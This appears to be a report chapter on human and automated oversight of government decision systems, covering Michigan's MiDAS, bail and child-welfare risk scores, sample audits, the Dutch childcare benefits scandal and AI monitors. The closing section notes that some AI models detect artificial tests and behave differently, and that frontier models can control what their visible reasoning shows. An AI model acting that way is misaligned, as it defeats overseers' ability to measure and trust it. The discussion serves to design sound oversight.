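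### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan had committed fraud. According to the court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a lawsuit over the system, MiDAS flagged a claim, produced a questionnaire for the claimant, applied a logic tree, issued a notice of fraud and started collecting money. Staff could take over any step except producing the questionnaire.

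A claimant could be found guilty of fraud just for not returning the questionnaire, but some claimants never received it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS looked back over six years of claims and sent some questionnaires to dormant online accounts. The notice also didn't explain why the system suspected fraud.

News reports often give error rates of 93% for fully automated cases and 44% for cases with some human involvement. The 93% comes from an early review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) paired it with a figure of about 44% from a second review that was half finished. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud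 determinations* (2017), released the same day, put the second figure at 47.5%.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which allow a fairer comparison. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

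The published figures can't show whether investigators prevented about half of the errors, because they cover only people who received a fraud penalty and omit anyone an investigator cleared. Investigators could have cleared most of the innocent people they reviewed, or none of them. Suppose they received 1,000 flagged claimants with the same mix as the computer-only group, 850 innocent of fraud and 150 guilty. If they penalised all 150 guilty people and 118 innocent ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, and they would have cleared 86% of the innocent. The error rate would also be 44% if they received a stronger set of cases, in which only 44% of people were innocent, and cleared nobody.

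According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases that staff worked on also included contact with the claimant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking people for their side of the story, which an automated system could also do if its messages reached them.

In the half-finished review of cases with staff involvement, 72% of reversals occurred because the agency had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This practice, which is close to the mistake behind Robodebt, accounts for about 4,900 false or unsupported findings, even though staff were involved in the process. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

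A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant did nothing wrong. The agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. In most reversals in the final review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Even so, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Judges who override a risk score

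Bail decisions offer better evidence because courts record what released defendants do next. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial sees a risk score but can ignore it. The score estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 54% of its recommendations to detain. A judge may override because they prefer to release more people, which isn't an error. To separate this preference from skill, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

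effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm.

For example, if a judge releases 80% of defendants, the judge's choices are compared with releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A positive result means the judge made worse choices than the algorithm.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behavior of the defendants they released shows roughly how the whole group would have behaved. The study extrapolated from those judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided.

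Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. A reviewer who overturned a random 1% of the benefits agency's claims would correct 20 of its 2,000 errors and create 980 new ones.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones, which makes it hard for an agency to let only its best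 reviewers override the algorithm.

These judges had little chance to gather information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore good evidence about quick review of a file but weaker evidence about a proper hearing.

Researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings, the court official received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on age, charges and criminal record, along with a recommendation. In the other half, the official decided without them. The official mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people without a deposit.

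*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 early cases, all decided by one judge. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and about 75% when the judge had, but seeing them didn't reduce the judge's mistakes. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers used what they knew about the people the judge released on a signature bond to calculate the best and worst results it could have had. Even on the most favourable assumptions, following the PSA alone would have meant demanding cash bail from more people who didn't need it than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts.

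The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores changed decisions but not what happened afterwards. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the official saw the PSA. Across all cases, 28% of people were accused of new criminal activity with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in this county. They also estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, in which case even perfect advice could have achieved little.

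Decisions can change for particular groups even when there is no effect on average. An early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may help explain why the algorithm seems to do better than judges in the mid-Atlantic city and worse in Dane County. When the Dane County judge decided alone, the judge demanded cash bail in 25% of cases, while following the PSA would have meant demanding it in 36%. A harsher decision-maker restricts more harmless people even if it ranks risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. The city's scores also predicted misconduct well, whereas Dane County's did not. A government that replaces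 a person with a score should therefore decide how strict to be before comparing their accuracy.

Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids for judges have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Social workers who correct a risk score

Child-protection offices have to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from government records about the family. For a time after the model's launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed it wrong values, often zeros, and workers didn't know that some of the scores they saw were wrong.

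De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. They recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals. When workers saw a middling score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. After their visits, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had been right to worry.

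Workers were less good at overriding false alarms. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation that a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the families in this group, and 57% of those placed there by mistake. What the caller said, which the score left out, may have justified some of those investigations. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study can't show how workers would cope with a model that made much larger errors.

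Researchers have also studied the same tool to see whether people make an algorithm fairer. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. After the county supplied better data, the researchers repeated their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

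| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap stayed about as wide as it was before they had the tool. In the original study, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but in the repeat, with new data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. When a governor compares staff with a system, the result is likely to depend just as much on which cases the analyst leaves out.

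The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children from November 2020. For a random half of families, the teams choosing whom to investigate could see a risk score based on the family's past contact with social services. Children in that half later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. Their average score on a broader index of possible harm was only slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, but the number with extreme values was less than half as large.

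The teams investigated about the same share of children as before and didn't investigate more of the high scorers, so they didn't get this result by following the score. Their notes show that they talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

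The fall in the trial's harm index was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the conclusion that workers using it would do better than the algorithm alone is an estimate. The trial also tested adding an algorithm to an office's existing staff, whereas the benefits agency is deciding whether to cut staff.

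This kind of review is also expensive. The Colorado teams had about five members, and a quarter of their discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. At the benefits agency's rates, five people talking for 15 minutes would cost 45 euros. Even if they caught 90% of errors and overturned only 1% of correct decisions, the discussion would be worth holding only for claims with more than about a 9% chance of error, which means only the 5,000 high-risk claims.

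### Why the results differ

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern fits the government studies reasonably well.

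One likely reason is that reviewers help when they have information the system lacks. The Colorado teams had heard the allegation, which their model couldn't read, and Allegheny's call workers had the call and the correct records. The bail judges mostly had a report. A caseworker at the benefits agency will probably add little by rereading the file the AI used, but may learn by phoning the claimant that a payslip belongs to someone else.

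This advantage may not last. The Colorado model was a simple statistical formula that worked from coded records. A current language model could also read the call notes, and an agent could phone the employer. People would then need another source of information, such as a home visit or an honest conversation that a claimant wouldn't have with a machine. Studies of older tools can't show how much human reviewers would still add.

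The effort it takes to disagree also matters. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag, and they still rejected a third of them. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends immigration cases for action. The Guardian reported in November 2024, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected the tool's recommendation but not if they accepted it. Suppose the benefits agency did the same and the explanation took 10 minutes. Rejecting a proposed decision would take twice as long as accepting it, so a manager who judged staff by how many claims they closed would be rewarding agreement. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the bias but make every review slower.

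Reviewers' decisions also depend on who will be blamed for mistakes. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases and not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could blame the algorithm if something went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges faced the opposite pressure before competitive elections and became much more likely to follow advice to detain. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra scrutiny made judges more cautious but not more accurate.

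Some errors are much easier to see than others, which is part of the problem. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the whole city may hear about it, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. The benefits agency has a similar imbalance, except that wrongly refused claimants can complain if they understand the decision, and in Michigan some of them had never seen the questionnaire.

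Officials don't necessarily trust a machine more than they trust a colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group. The civil servants didn't, but a recent national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits may have made them more cautious. The experiments used hypothetical cases. They also measured trust in one adviser relative to the other, so people might still have trusted both too much.

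### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks lawmakers have ignored most of this evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. This definition covers approvers and some on-the-loop operators, but not governors.

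Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The documents take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest documents call for human involvement to be "meaningful", as Washington State's facial recognition law does.

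He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require, such as spotting a wrong prediction. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a government can justify using a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who is often a junior employee with little power over the system.

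Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would begin before an agency adopts an algorithm. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight, but the agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. Adding a reviewer wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or isn't trustworthy. The agency would then publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

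Publishing the plan for MiDAS would have given lawyers and claimants' groups a chance to criticise it before the system made 40,000 automated findings. The plan was to infer weekly work from quarterly wages, which is easy to criticise on paper.

The Allegheny and Colorado studies are evidence against Green's pessimism about people's ability to oversee algorithms. In both places, experienced staff with their own information did better than the algorithm would have done alone, at least by some measures. But the studies don't refute his proposal, which would allow human oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. The Colorado trial is close to the kind of evidence he asks for.

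Johann Laux, another legal scholar, agrees that human overseers are unreliable but is more hopeful. In a 2023 article, he argues that democracies have long used measures such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons to limit the damage fallible officials can do. Governments could apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI. The Colorado teams, which had to agree unanimously, give this some support, though the trial didn't compare them with individuals working alone.

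Green's plan has a practical problem because an agency can't know how its own staff will use an algorithm until they have tried it. If the public must see evidence of how staff use the algorithm before any use is allowed, no agency could ever collect that evidence. A limited trial with a fixed end date would solve most of this problem, if the approval rule allowed one.

The plan also requires evidence for algorithms but not for existing practice. Without the tool, Colorado's workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk. A government that rejects a tool for lack of evidence keeps the errors its staff already make. The fairest version of Green's test would measure current practice in the same way and approve the algorithm if the algorithm does better.

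### Discretion, delay and public acceptance

All of these studies need a way to count decisions as right or wrong. That works for missed court dates, but less well when the law leaves room for judgment. Suppose the benefits law lets staff accept a late claim for "good reason", and a woman applied three weeks late because her child was dying. One caseworker might accept the claim at once, while another might ask for a hospital letter. An audit can record that they disagree, but no data will show which of them was wrong.

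Green describes this as a conflict built into the work of officials who deal with the public. They are supposed to treat everyone alike by following rules, and also to respond to each person's circumstances. Doing more of one means doing less of the other, and he cites the view that no balance is objectively correct. A legislature could settle the late-claims question by listing the acceptable reasons, which would make the decision easy to automate. But any list will leave somebody out, and mercy is largely what officials do for those people.

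Human discretion can also harm people. The bail study was a natural experiment, possible only because defendants were assigned judges by chance and the judge strongly affected whether they were released. A defendant who stays in jail because of the rota suffers an injustice that a single rule would have avoided. But if that rule were wrong, it would repeat the same error for the next thousand defendants.

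Review also takes time, and the people who wait are usually not the ones it helps. Suppose the benefits agency's staff checked all 80,000 proposed grants, adding three days to each claim, and caught half of the 1,000 wrongful payments. For every wrongful payment they stopped, 158 people entitled to their money would wait three days longer for it. The agency could put a price on those days, but a delay that one family hardly notices could leave another without electricity.

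People may also object to a machine's decision even when it is accurate. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions dehumanising, and less fair and trustworthy than human ones. Protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Grimon and Mills note that some US states have held back from using child-protection tools for fear of racial bias, although in their trial the tool seems to have reduced the excess investigation of low-risk Black children.

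A government could win acceptance by having an official sign every decision, but if the official approves nearly everything without reading it, people are trusting a check that doesn't exist and will probably stop trusting it after the first scandal. The benefits agency's mandate is more honest because it lets the system grant claims openly and gives a caseworker to anyone who asks. The number who ask would give the governor some idea of how people feel about the system, though it would miss those who dislike it but can't wait for a caseworker.

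## Checking the system as a whole: sample audits, statistics and automated monitors

The benefits agency's mandate allows its AI system to grant most claims without anyone reading them. The head of benefits decisions, who governs the system, still needs to know how often it is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes and whom they hurt. The head can learn much of this by having people decide a small random sample of the claims again, at a hundredth of the cost of reviewing them all.

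### How a sample audit works

At the end of the month, the agency lists all 100,000 decisions, including those made by caseworkers, and uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 of them. Managers and suppliers have no say in the choice. Nobody knows beforehand which claims will be picked, so nobody can take special care over them.

An auditor decides each claim from its documents, without seeing the system's decision. Hiding that decision protects against automation bias. If the two decisions differ, a second auditor works out which is right and notes the sum involved and the likely cause of the difference.

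Suppose the auditors find 20 wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* claims is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. At 10 minutes a claim, the audit takes 167 hours and costs 6,000 euros.

The formula doesn't include the total number of claims. If the agency grew to 10 million claims a month, an audit of 1,000 would give the same margin, while reviewing every claim would take almost 14,000 people. Halving the margin, though, takes four times as many audited claims.

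The causes of the errors matter as much as the error rate. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, distinguishes two sources of variation in factory output. Common causes belong to the system, and only management can remove them. Individual employees can do something about special causes. About five of the auditors' 20 errors would have a common cause, the misread rule on part-time earnings.

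An audit of this size is slow to reveal changes in the error rate. If the rate rose from 2% to 3%, the agency would make 1,000 more wrong decisions a month, but the auditors would find about 30 errors instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If the auditors find no case of a particular serious mistake in 1,000 claims, it could still be happening up to about 300 times a month.

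Auditors also make mistakes. If they were no better than the agency's ordinary reviewers, who catch half of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, they would report about 20 errors in the sample, but only 10 would be real, and the total would match the true number only by luck. If the true error rate then doubled to 4%, they would report only 3%. Having two people decide every sampled claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would take at least 333 hours, which is still very little compared with a full review. It would also show how often two competent people disagree, which is a fairer benchmark than perfection where the law leaves room for judgment.

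### Small groups and stratified samples

Suppose that 2% of claimants belong to a group whose foreign payslips the system often misreads, and that it gets 10% of their claims wrong. That is 200 wrong decisions a month among 2,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about 20 of theirs. The chance that none of the 20 contains an error is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the audit would miss the problem about one month in eight.

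Even when the audit finds errors in the group, the governor can't conclude much. A group with a 10% error rate would average two errors in 20 claims, but a group with the ordinary 2% rate would also have two or more about 6% of the time. If the agency compared 30 groups with 20 audited claims each, one or two would look alarming by chance.

The remedy is stratified sampling, which means dividing the claims into groups (strata) and drawing a separate random sample from each. The agency could audit 300 claims from the small group and 700 from everyone else:

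| Sample of 1,000 claims | Audited claims from the group | Margin for the group | Margin for the whole agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 20 | Too wide to use | 0.9 points |
| Stratified | 300 | About 3 points | 1.0 points |

The overall estimate becomes only slightly less precise, but the agency has to weight each group by its real size when it combines the results. The auditors would find about 30 errors in the group and 13 elsewhere, and adding these up without weighting would give an error rate of 4.3% instead of 2%.

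Stratified sampling works only for groups the governor has thought of and can identify in the records. It also can't cover every group at once, since auditing 300 claims from each of 30 groups would mean auditing 9,000 claims. The agency could audit a few groups each month in rotation, and audit a group sooner if complaints suggest a problem.

### Quality control in benefit agencies

The case for managing benefit decisions in this way is older than AI. In a 1974 article on what he called the management side of due process, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wanted the courts to make sure that benefit agencies used quality control properly. In *How Much of What Quality* (1980), he considered how much quality control was worth paying for. A US disability claim was then worth about 30,000 dollars on average, and the government spent less than 500 dollars deciding it. On those figures, getting one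 more decision in 100 right would justify spending 60% more on administration.

Mashaw distrusted that calculation because refusing someone who qualifies leaves the 30,000 dollars with taxpayers rather than destroying it. The harm depends on how much more the claimant needed the money than taxpayers did, and that difference is far greater for someone who clearly can't work than for someone near the legal borderline. Errors in borderline cases are therefore less harmful, and also harder for auditors to identify.

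He was more worried about how audits affect the officials who decide claims. If reviewers mostly check awards, officials learn that refusing is safer. Audits can also bias an AI system, because engineers correct the mistakes that auditors report. If the audits cover only payments, each correction will tend to make the system stricter, and the audits will miss the wrongful refusals that result.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) is already a kind of governor for human decision-makers. State agencies decide whether disability claimants meet the medical criteria, while the SSA writes the rules and measures the results. Every three months, the SSA reviews about 70 randomly chosen approvals and 70 refusals from each state, then weights the results to reflect the full workload. It illustrates the margin of error with an example accuracy rate of 94.2%, plus or minus 3.19 points. In fiscal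 year 2006, these reviews covered 38,190 cases, or about 1.5% of initial claims, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2008).

The SSA also runs a second kind of review, described in its March 2026 manual, *Types of Federal Quality Reviews*. A predictive model selects approvals that are likely to be wrong, and staff check them before they take effect. The law requires the agency to check at least half of favourable decisions in this way. This catches more errors than a random sample of the same size, but it can't be used by itself to estimate the overall error rate, just as the benefits agency can't use a 20% error rate among its high-risk claims to estimate the rate among the rest.

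The review system also has the kind of imbalance that worried Mashaw. Targeted reviews of refusals are discretionary, and the errors they find don't count against a state's accuracy score. The random reviews cover approvals and refusals equally, which limits the effect of this imbalance.

A high accuracy figure can depend on a narrow definition of error. The SSA reported 94% accuracy in the early 1990s, but GAO's *Social Security Disability*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that the reviews were designed to catch only judgments that were clearly wrong. Mashaw's argument about borderline cases gives a reason for that choice, but readers of the 94% figure would need to know that the reviews were limited in this way.

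Overall accuracy figures can also hide serious problems in a small programme. The SSA makes "critical payments" to people in dire need or under court orders, among others. Its inspector general examined a random sample of 175 and estimated that staff had correctly processed only 62% of 70,980 such payments, according to a report quoted in *Critical Payment Errors* (2026). The US government's *Disability Insurance (DI)* page reports payment accuracy of 98.4% for the whole disability insurance programme in fiscal year 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, since they cover different years and use different measures of accuracy. But an official who saw only the 98.4% figure would have had no reason to look at critical payments.

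Checking decisions doesn't guarantee that they improve. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied more than 500,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a team of experienced lawyers reviewed randomly chosen draft decisions and corrected legal errors. The random selection allowed the researchers to compare reviewed cases with the others, and the reviewed cases fared no better in the courts. The researchers concluded that the board had used the programme to satisfy Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". One of them had run the board's quality review office, so this was partly an insider's judgment.

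### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped paying childcare benefits to thousands of parents and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that officials labelled many of the parents fraudsters and shared their details across government. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax office's conduct, and the government resigned in January 2021.

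The process included a risk classification model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). The tax office used the scores to choose which parents an official would check further. Dutch News (2021) reports that Amnesty found the model included the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave non-citizens higher risk scores. Officials and harsh repayment rules then turned the checks into debts.

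The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to be selected across all forms of supervision. In 2014, the risk model was eight times more likely to select them for further checks. They were also seven times more likely to be labelled "intentional/gross negligence", which usually meant they had to repay the full amount whether or not they could afford it. The analysis came four years after the scandal became public, and the institute's chair said it was the first detailed answer to whether the tax office had treated these parents differently.

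An ordinary accuracy audit could have missed this. Suppose 5% of parents in every group make a small mistake on their forms, and the tax office checks 1% of parents of Dutch descent and 8% of the others. Out of every 10,000 parents in each group, it would penalise 5 parents of Dutch descent and 40 of the others. Each penalty would match the rules, so an auditor who applied those rules would find no errors. A governor also has to compare how often the system selects people from different groups for checks, and ask whether the penalty itself is fair.

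Making that comparison requires data that an agency may not be allowed to hold. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that in May 2018 the tax office still held dual-nationality records on more than 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", and later fined the tax office 2.75 million euros, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. A benefits agency can reduce the conflict with data protection rules by leaving the analysis to a separate body, so that the officials and software deciding claims have no access to data on anyone's origin.

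The number of families harmed is still disputed. An early estimate was about 26,000 parents, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people as victims. Each received 30,000 euros or more, and the mistake delayed help for actual victims. The ministry replied that it couldn't reliably determine the number without reassessing every file. But a sample audit that reassessed 1,000 randomly chosen files would give the share of mistaken awards to within about 3 percentage points, although it wouldn't identify the mistaken awards outside the sample.

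The state's liability is still growing. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### Appeals, complaints, drift and test cases

Governors usually get other evidence sooner than audit results, and much of it is free. Appeals are the most familiar example. If 50 people appeal against refusals in a month and 25 win, the reversal rate is 50%, but the error rate among all refusals may be lower because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. In Mashaw's time, federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the disability refusals that reached them. He thought most cases at the earlier hearing stage were close ones, which are poor evidence about the great majority of claims.

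A low reversal rate can be just as misleading, because appeals, like requests for a caseworker, miss overpayments and people who don't know they can ask. Judges may also apply the same bad rule as the agency. Critics accused the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, of failing to see that demanding thousands of euros over a tiny error was disproportionate.

Complaints can reveal a pattern that a random sample could miss. According to Dutch News (2019), a daycare centre in Almere told the Data Protection Authority that half of its parents had lost their benefits and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A national sample of 1,000 claims might not have included a single family from that centre. But the number of complaints can jump after a television report even if the decisions haven't changed, so the governor should treat a cluster of complaints as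 a reason to draw a special sample, not as a measurement.

Drift is a gradual change in the claims a system receives or in the decisions it makes. If the share of claims the benefits system grants in full rises from 80% to 84% over six months, software can raise an alarm long before an audit detects a change in accuracy. The cause might be a fault or a recession that has made more people eligible. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that complex systems usually fail through drift and not through single bad decisions, so overseers should watch trends as well as violations. The paper offers no data, and two of the worst failures in benefits administration don't fit its account. Australia's income averaging and Michigan's wage averaging were wrong from the start, so monitoring for drift would not have revealed the errors.

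The agency can also submit invented claims with known answers to test a new version of the system before it affects real claimants. Pairs of claims are especially useful. If two claims differ only in the applicant's citizenship but get different risk scores, the governor has direct evidence that the system has the same fault as the Dutch model. But test cases cover only situations that somebody has imagined, and someone who misunderstands the part-time earnings rule will write the wrong answer into the test. A supplier that knows the cases can also tune its system to pass them. The invented claims need to look like ordinary ones, because some AI models can detect artificial tests and may behave differently in real work.

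### AI systems that monitor AI systems

An AI monitor is a second system that checks the first one's decisions or actions. Its main advantage is scale. Suppose the benefits agency has a monitor read all 100,000 claims, and the monitor flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones. That would be 1,600 errors and 1,960 correct decisions, and five reviewers could handle all 3,560 claims. A random audit corrects only the 20 or so errors it finds. A monitor can also outperform people at a clearly defined check, as Claude Code's classifier did with dangerous commands.

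The monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose both misread the rule on part-time earnings. The monitor would then approve all 500 of those errors and catch 80% of the other 1,500, so 800 errors would get through instead of 400. It would also agree with the system slightly more often (96.8% of the time instead of 96.4%), so the shared mistake would make a report on their agreement rate look better.

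A monitor built on the same AI model as the system it checks is likely to make the same mistakes. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Developers may have trained both models on much of the same text, and a forged payslip that deceives one may deceive the other. If the monitor's instructions copy the agency's mistaken guidance, any competent model will repeat the error. The agency should therefore have different people write the monitor's instructions, working directly from the statute.

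Shankar S proposes a test of independence for human oversight in *Response to Consultation*, comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An arrangement passes if three things are independent of the AI system under oversight: what triggers human attention, what information the overseer gets, and the power to interrupt or override. If any of them isn't, the institution should treat the arrangement as part of the system, not as oversight of it. Alerts triggered by the system's own low confidence fail the test because a system that is confidently wrong "will not summon its own supervisor".

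This proposal comes from one risk adviser and also promotes the adviser's own working paper, but it translates well into requirements for the benefits agency. The monitor should check every claim, including those the system classifies as easy. It should read the original payslip, not the system's summary of it. It should be able to hold a payment through the payment system, without relying on the agent that requested it.

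A monitor could meet all these requirements and still apply the law wrongly in the same way as the system it checks. Shankar S describes a similar problem among banks. If many of them rely on alerts from one model, a fault in it can make their decisions worse and also make the problem harder for them to notice. The same could happen to ministries that buy from one supplier.

Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning may also miss problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

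Human audits can measure how independent a monitor is. Over six months, the benefits agency's auditors would find about 120 errors in their random samples. A monitor that works as well on real claims as in testing should have flagged about 96 of them, while one that shares the misreading of the part-time earnings rule would have flagged about 72. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the causes the auditors recorded would show what produced it.

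The monitor can make the human audit more precise in return. If the agency draws 200 of the audited claims from those the monitor flagged and 800 from those it passed, and weights the results by each group's share of all claims, the margin of error falls from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.5 with no extra staff time. This works because the monitor separates risky claims from safe ones fairly well. People still determine which decisions are wrong. But if the auditors could see the monitor's flags, they might look for errors only in the flagged claims.

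Somebody also has to check the people who run the audits and monitors. Mashaw called this "monitoring the monitors" and imagined an independent "super-bureau" that would examine how benefit agencies work and hear complaints about their systems. US inspectors general do a narrower version of this by reviewing the figures agencies publish on improper payments. For fiscal year 2025, the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that the SSA had met all ten reporting requirements for its retirement and disability insurance programmes, but only eight for its programme for people with low incomes. Such an outside body could draw the benefits agency's sample of 1,000 claims and appoint the auditors itself, so that the officials responsible for the system wouldn't control the evidence of how well it works.

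## Stopping the system and correcting its errors

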